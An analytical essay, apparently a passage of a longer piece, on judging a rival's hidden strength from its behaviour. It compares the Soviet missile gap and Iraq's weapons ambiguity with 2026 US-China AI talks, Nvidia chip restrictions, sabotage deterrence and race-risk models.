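On 21 September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. That was still too high, but it was low enough to show that the Soviet Union had no missile lead. The columnist Joseph Alsop published this main finding four days later.

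The government then told Khrushchev that it knew. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech at Hot Springs, Virginia, that after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. Time's *Our Real Strength* reported that President Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text. Gilpatric later said, in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, that one purpose of the speech was to respond to Soviet pressure on Berlin.

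The speech cannot explain why Khrushchev gave up his second deadline, because he did so on 17 October, before it was given. He might have been reacting to Alsop's column, or have decided that the Berlin Wall, which went up in August, had solved his most urgent problem there. Being found out did not make him cautious for long, since he sent missiles to Cuba the following year.

Gilpatric also told WGBH, long afterwards, that he and his colleagues had realised by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. If he remembered correctly, the Pentagon's civilian leaders were months ahead of the official estimate, but people tend to remember having been right early. President Eisenhower has a better claim to having been right early, because he told Congress in January 1961 that the missile gap showed every sign of being a fiction. The speech is quoted in dwkcommentaries'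 *Conflicting Opinions Regarding the Relative Strength of U.S. and Soviet Missiles, 1960-1962*.

### Iraq's missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Charles Duelfer, who became deputy head of the inspections, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, at first handed over only the most obvious missiles and chemical weapons. Within weeks, Saddam's officials were keeping inspectors out of places known to contain weapons materials.

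Iraq obstructed inspectors in 1991 because it had something to hide, so it was reasonable in 2002 to suspect that obstruction meant the same thing again. But Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons during 1991, and by 2002 it would have had reasons to be evasive whether or not it still had weapons.

Iraq shut weapons inspectors out after 1998 and readmitted them in November 2002 under threat of war. Its declarations were incomplete and inconsistent, and the American and British governments treated the gaps as evidence of hidden weapons. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, played the Security Council an intercepted order to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. The order sounded like a cover-up, but an American military study of captured Iraqi records later concluded that it was part of an attempt to comply with the UN's demands.

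The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Duelfer then led the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country and questioned its former leaders, including Saddam. According to RFE/RL, the main conclusion of Duelfer's report was that at the time of the invasion Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons and was not trying to restart its nuclear programme.

### One bluff, two audiences

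In a 2005 talk, Duelfer said Saddam might have created "a certain ambiguity" about his weapons out of pride and fear of Iran, according to Associated Press coverage reposted in Prairie Pundit's *Saddam's deterrence backfired* (2005). Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and Saddam and his advisers believed that chemical weapons had helped them win, according to PBS (2004). If Iraq had proved it had no such weapons, Iran would have found out too.

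Saddam was only partly bluffing. He wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons, according to the Duelfer report's key findings, which Britain's Iraq Inquiry quotes. The report calls Iran the pre-eminent motive for this policy. emptywheel's *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009) argues that the investigators set out to show an intention to rearm. Saddam's own account may also be unreliable, because he was a prisoner when they questioned him and fear of Iran was a more dignified explanation than miscalculation. But his fear is easy to believe after an eight-year war with Iran.

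Ambiguity about chemical weapons could protect Saddam for years and then fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Iran will leave Iraq alone if it thinks there is at least a 30% chance that Iraq has them, and the United States will invade if it thinks the chance is above 60%. Saddam is safe as long as both countries' estimates stay between 30% and 60%. Now suppose the attacks of 11 September 2001 lower the American threshold to 20%. If both countries see the same evidence, any estimate low enough to prevent an American invasion is too low to deter Iran.

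The Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* describes how Saddam Hussein first wanted the world to think he had weapons of mass destruction and later needed to convince the West that he did not. By then, his behaviour over the years had led people not to believe him. He may not have been sure of the truth himself, because frightened scientists kept telling him that the next wonder weapon was nearly ready.

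Duelfer told PBS that Iraq did give one accurate sign that it had no large stockpiles when it readmitted inspectors, which he called a "key indicator". This resembles a costly signal, since inspections are riskier for a state with something to hide. But Iraq had also let inspectors in when it did have weapons in 1991, and in 2002 it was under pressure from an army gathering on its border. Duelfer admitted that he had expected the search to find more.

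### Why the bluffs brought weapons instead of concessions

All three bluffs contained some truth, and rivals could not easily check the rest. Germany was building aircraft quickly, the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM before anyone else, and Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s.

They also did not need to be convinced before they reacted. Suppose a country loses 1 by preparing for a threat and 10 if a real one catches it unprepared. Preparing is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that the threat is real. Conceding takes much more confidence. In the one-offer example, B raises its offer only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that A is strong. A boast that raises B's estimate from 5% to 30% will therefore lead B to prepare but not to raise its offer.

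This is roughly what happened to Khrushchev. He got nothing in Berlin, while the United States reacted to the Soviet missile and satellite launches by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Iraq did worse, because its rival attacked.

Satellites and a spy exposed Khrushchev's bluff while he was still using it. Saddam's ended in an invasion, and nobody could search the whole country until afterwards. Hitler's was never really tested, because German factories caught up with his claims.

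### Was behaviour or poor intelligence more to blame?

Most of the error in the missile estimates would probably have occurred even if Khrushchev had kept quiet. Analysts worked mainly from factory space, test flights and guesses about what Soviet planners must want. In the CIA's *NIE 11-5-59* (1959), they explained that they gave considerable weight to estimated Soviet military requirements because they had so little positive intelligence. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) attributes the scare to the surge of Soviet tests and space flights that began in 1957. The CIA had a reputation to defend, but the origin of the figure of 500 supports its account.

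When better intelligence conflicted with a tough bargaining posture, observers also relied on the intelligence. Between June and September 1961, Khrushchev threatened the West over Berlin and the Wall went up, but the main intelligence estimate of his missile force fell from 50–100 launchers to 10–25.

Posture mattered more in 1935. A statement by Hitler in Berlin, rather than a photograph or an agent's report, helped shift British politics, although officials had better figures.

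Iraq is the hardest of the three cases to blame on poor intelligence alone. There was plenty of poor intelligence, including an informant's invented account of mobile germ laboratories, but inspectors were in the country for almost four months before the invasion and found no stockpiles. Officials already saw Iraq as an expert at concealment, and years of obstruction had convinced them that a guilty Iraq would show inspectors empty buildings. They could therefore conclude that it had moved the weapons in time, much as the American Air Force had explained away the missing launch sites.

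## What do the talks between the United States and China reveal about who leads in AI?

During 2026 the United States and China negotiated over artificial intelligence (AI) while each tried to judge how advanced the other's technology was. Neither government can search the other's AI laboratories, as inspectors could search Iraq for weapons, so commentators have looked for clues in which side asked for talks, which wanted rules and which refused to buy the other's chips.

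### Three summits

President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 14 and 15 May. The meeting produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), but the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI safety. Relations were less friendly than the ceremonies made them appear. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists several hostile American steps from around that time, including a White House memo that accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

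The leaders met again in Washington on 24 September. Earlier that month, as The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported, the US government had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a more expensive one. At the meeting Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed on a channel for AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

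On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, set out what he expected from the next meeting. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the countries would keep competing but would share methods of testing AI models and alert each other directly to serious incidents.

Six days later, as Trump set off for China, his administration restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often makes technology threats before such meetings. But the Commerce Department was also under heavy pressure at home, where reporters had accused it of ignoring chip smuggling. The rule might have come out that week even without the trip.

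Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Afterwards, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), does not mention that agreement. It says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, which is close to what Bessent described but commits neither country to anything. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

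### Does asking for talks, or for rules, show weakness?

Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the United States wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage. The newspaper *Global Times* wrote in July that American "panic" made sense because Chinese models were now competing on equal terms with the best American ones.

Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist whom Asia Times also quotes, thought instead that Trump was being friendly for tactical reasons before the November midterm elections, and that containment would become more obvious afterwards. The new chip rule did come out after the elections, but this supports Chen only mildly, because the United States had also taken hostile steps before them, in April and September.

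A request for talks is poor evidence of weakness, as Min argued about wartime talks. Even a country with a comfortable lead in AI would want to stop the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

Attitudes to rules are no easier to interpret, because each leader took the same position in the talks as he did at home. China already regulates algorithms and training data, and ten days before Xi arrived, Trump had called AI executives' requests for regulation a "hoax", as The Straits Times reported. An observer who knew only their domestic policies could have predicted that Xi would call for safeguards and Trump would resist rules, without knowing who was ahead. Their positions could also come from an American lead that Xi wants to slow and Trump wants to protect, and Trump did say in September that he wanted to preserve American leadership.

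### What an American diplomat hoped to learn

Jeannette Chu, senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, thinks the talks are a source of intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her as saying that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. Without it, she argued, the United States would cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities.

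Chu expects to learn about Chinese AI from the content of the discussions, not from how firmly Chinese diplomats bargain. The content is a more plausible source of evidence, especially if the two sides compare how they test models. A delegation that asks detailed questions about one kind of failure may have seen that failure in its own laboratories.

There are two problems with this. Chinese officials can read Chu's remarks too, and a government that expects its counterpart to look for vulnerabilities has reason to say little about them. The officials in the room may also know little, as some Soviet delegates did at the SALT talks. This may be a bigger problem with AI, because companies own most of the advanced systems, whereas the Soviet state owned its weapons.

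### The chips China would not let in

The most discussed clue is China's treatment of Nvidia's chips, which it began discouraging its companies from buying in 2025. Late that year Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best. If American chips were as valuable as Washington believed, China should have bought as many as it could. Instead the Chinese government held them back:

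| 2026 | What happened to the H200s |
|---|---|
| July | China considers letting companies buy 200,000. A US official tells Congress that very few have reached China |
| August | ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, receive about 10,000 each |
| November | Hundreds of thousands sit unused in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland |

The July figures come from Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026) and Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). The August figure comes from Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), and the Hong Kong report comes from *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны* (2026), on the Russian technology site CNews.

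China may have refused Nvidia's H200 chips because it was confident in its own, or as a bargaining move. If China shows that it can do without the H200, the United States cannot ask for much in return for selling it, and might offer something better. Hsiao (2026), in *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies*, comes close to the second explanation by connecting China's policy with shifts in American export leverage.

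Chinese companies' requests for American chips are strong evidence against the first reading, at least for chips used to train AI models. According to Zafar, the 200,000 chips under consideration in July were less than half of what the companies had asked for. Companies with enough good domestic chips would not have asked for more than 400,000 American ones. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said China wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

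Chinese chipmakers are also at a severe disadvantage because the United States has kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019. Asia Times reports that they have turned to second-hand, mid-range machines to make AI chips. Bessent, who has an interest in making the restrictions look effective, said China was probably "many years behind".

James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes domestic chips as having cornered the Chinese market. This is weak support for the first reading, because domestic chips would dominate any market from which the government excluded most foreign ones. A better sign of quality would be Chinese companies choosing domestic chips when they were free to buy Nvidia's.

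The evidence is less clear on whether China was bargaining. If it was hoping for better chips, it had not got them by November, when Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and the United States had just tightened the rules. A simpler explanation is that China was protecting its chipmakers from competition while they caught up. A government might do that because its country's chips are weak, so the refusal may have reflected a lack of confidence, even though it looked confident. Bessent blamed the low sales on "a paucity of orders", but Chinese companies had asked for plenty of chips and their government stood in the way.

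### What outsiders can see

In 1961 satellites settled the argument over Soviet missiles because a launch site was too big to hide. Large data centres are also hard to hide, and governments can count chips and track a site's electricity use, but a photograph does not show what is running inside. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. They worry that two countries could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would probably win a war.

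Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, and aerial imagery can't reveal them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than the leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

After a company releases a model, outsiders can test it, and if the company publishes the model itself, as many Chinese companies do, they can also examine how it works. This shows them only the minimum the company can do, because it may have a better model that it has not released. That unreleased model would be the hidden lead. When Anthropic released Mythos in April, the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks raised concern in both Washington and Beijing. Both governments therefore learned about that ability before their leaders met in May, without having to infer it from anyone's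 negotiating posture.

### Sabotage needs a visible target

This difficulty matters for a strategy that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. They expect that if one country seeks dominance through superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), its rivals will sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. Fear of sabotage should then deter countries from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

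AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that a country can only sabotage a project it knows about. It gives four reasons for doubt: chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, a breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it, the work is spread across many laboratories, and the spying could itself cause a crisis, especially because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably also steal it.

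The United States might misread China's stockpiling of chips for an ordinary national cloud service and attack needlessly, or it might miss a new kind of model altogether. A country that fears sabotage also has a motive to feign weakness, for example by spreading false reports that it is behind. These problems don't rule out deterrence by sabotage, since a project that needed an enormous new data centre would still be hard to hide.

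### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

A country could try to convince its rivals that it would not abuse a lead, instead of hiding one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this if it were on course for a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will provide such an advantage, but a rival might attack first merely because it fears that AI will, as in the earlier example of preventive war.

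One reason costly signals work badly here is the power shift problem, in which a penalty that is large today may be trivial to a country that has become far more powerful. Suppose the United States would lose reputation worth 5 by breaking a public promise. If it would gain 3 by exploiting its rivals, even an aggressive government would keep the promise. If a decisive advantage raised that gain to 50, an aggressive government would make the promise now and break it later, so the promise would not distinguish it from a restrained government.

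The type shift problem is that a state's type can change, while most signalling models assume it is fixed. A restrained president may have an aggressive successor, or may become aggressive when nobody is left to resist. Even a perfectly convincing signal of the current government's intentions would therefore be weak evidence of what happens in ten years.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it and whether it would use it against them. In an invented example, if China puts these chances at 50%, 50% and 40%, it sees a 10% chance of all three. If it would attack at anything above 8%, the United States could prevent this by lowering the last figure to 30%, which would reduce the overall chance to 7.5%. If China were certain that the United States would get the advantage, the United States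 would have to lower that figure to 8%.

By this standard, the friendliness in Shenzhen was almost worthless as a signal. An agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions is better than nothing, but an aggressive government could sign it too, since it would give up very little.

### Is it safer to know how close the race is?

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager have modelled how knowledge of a rival's progress affects the risks each side takes in a technology race. A much simpler example of a race with invented numbers shows why more knowledge can help or hurt.

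In a simple model, two countries are either level in AI or eight months apart. Each can work carefully or rush, and rushing saves six months. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, but if the winner rushed, there is a 40% chance of a disaster that leaves both with 0.

If both sides know that they are level, both rush, because rushing is the better choice whatever the other does. Rushing is worth 0.6 against a careful rival, while being careful is worth 0.5, and it is worth 0.3 against a rival that rushes, while being careful is worth 0. If both know that they are eight months apart, rushing cannot change who wins, so neither has a reason to rush.

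If neither knows the gap, the decision depends on how likely they think a level race is. Suppose first that each country is equally likely to be ahead, level or behind. Care is then worth 0.5 against a careful rival, compared with 0.4 for rushing, and it is also slightly better against a rival that rushes. But if the chance of a level race is 80%, rushing is better whatever the rival does. The overall risk of disaster is:

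| | Both know the gap | Neither knows the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One-third chance that they are level | 13% | 0% |
| 80% chance that they are level | 32% | 40% |

Knowing the size of the gap between two rivals is dangerous when it reveals an unexpectedly close race, and helpful when it reveals a clear leader. In this example, a country's belief about the gap matters as much as the gap itself. If the Chinese government had taken the American request for talks as proof that the two countries were level, it would have had a reason to rush even if one was ahead.

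### Which inferences does the public record support?

The best public evidence about who leads comes from the models. The Straits Times reports three estimates. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, put China three to six months behind. In 2026 the US Commerce Department judged one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the best. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, said in August that China was winning in models that anyone can download and was probably not far off at the frontier. The estimates differ on the size of the gap, but none puts China ahead at the frontier.

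A lead of some months in models does not necessarily give a country a lead in capability, meaning what it could do if talks failed, because its army still has to buy the technology and learn to use it. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a conference in June that China's greatest advantage lay in having more factories and more uses for AI, and never in building the largest model.

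The negotiations support a few narrower conclusions. Chinese companies wanted far more American chips than their government let in, so domestic chips were not yet meeting their needs. The United States was willing to annoy China days before a summit to protect its advantage in chips, which suggests it values that advantage, or at least that it could not risk looking careless with it. Both governments were worried enough about accidents to agree on a way to warn each other.

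Who asked for talks, who wanted rules and how warmly the leaders greeted each other are not good evidence of who leads in AI, because each has an ordinary explanation that would apply whichever country was ahead. The record also cannot rule out a hidden lead. If a laboratory in either country had an unreleased model far better than anything its rivals knew of, it might not have told its government, and a government that did know would have had good reason to negotiate as if nothing had changed.
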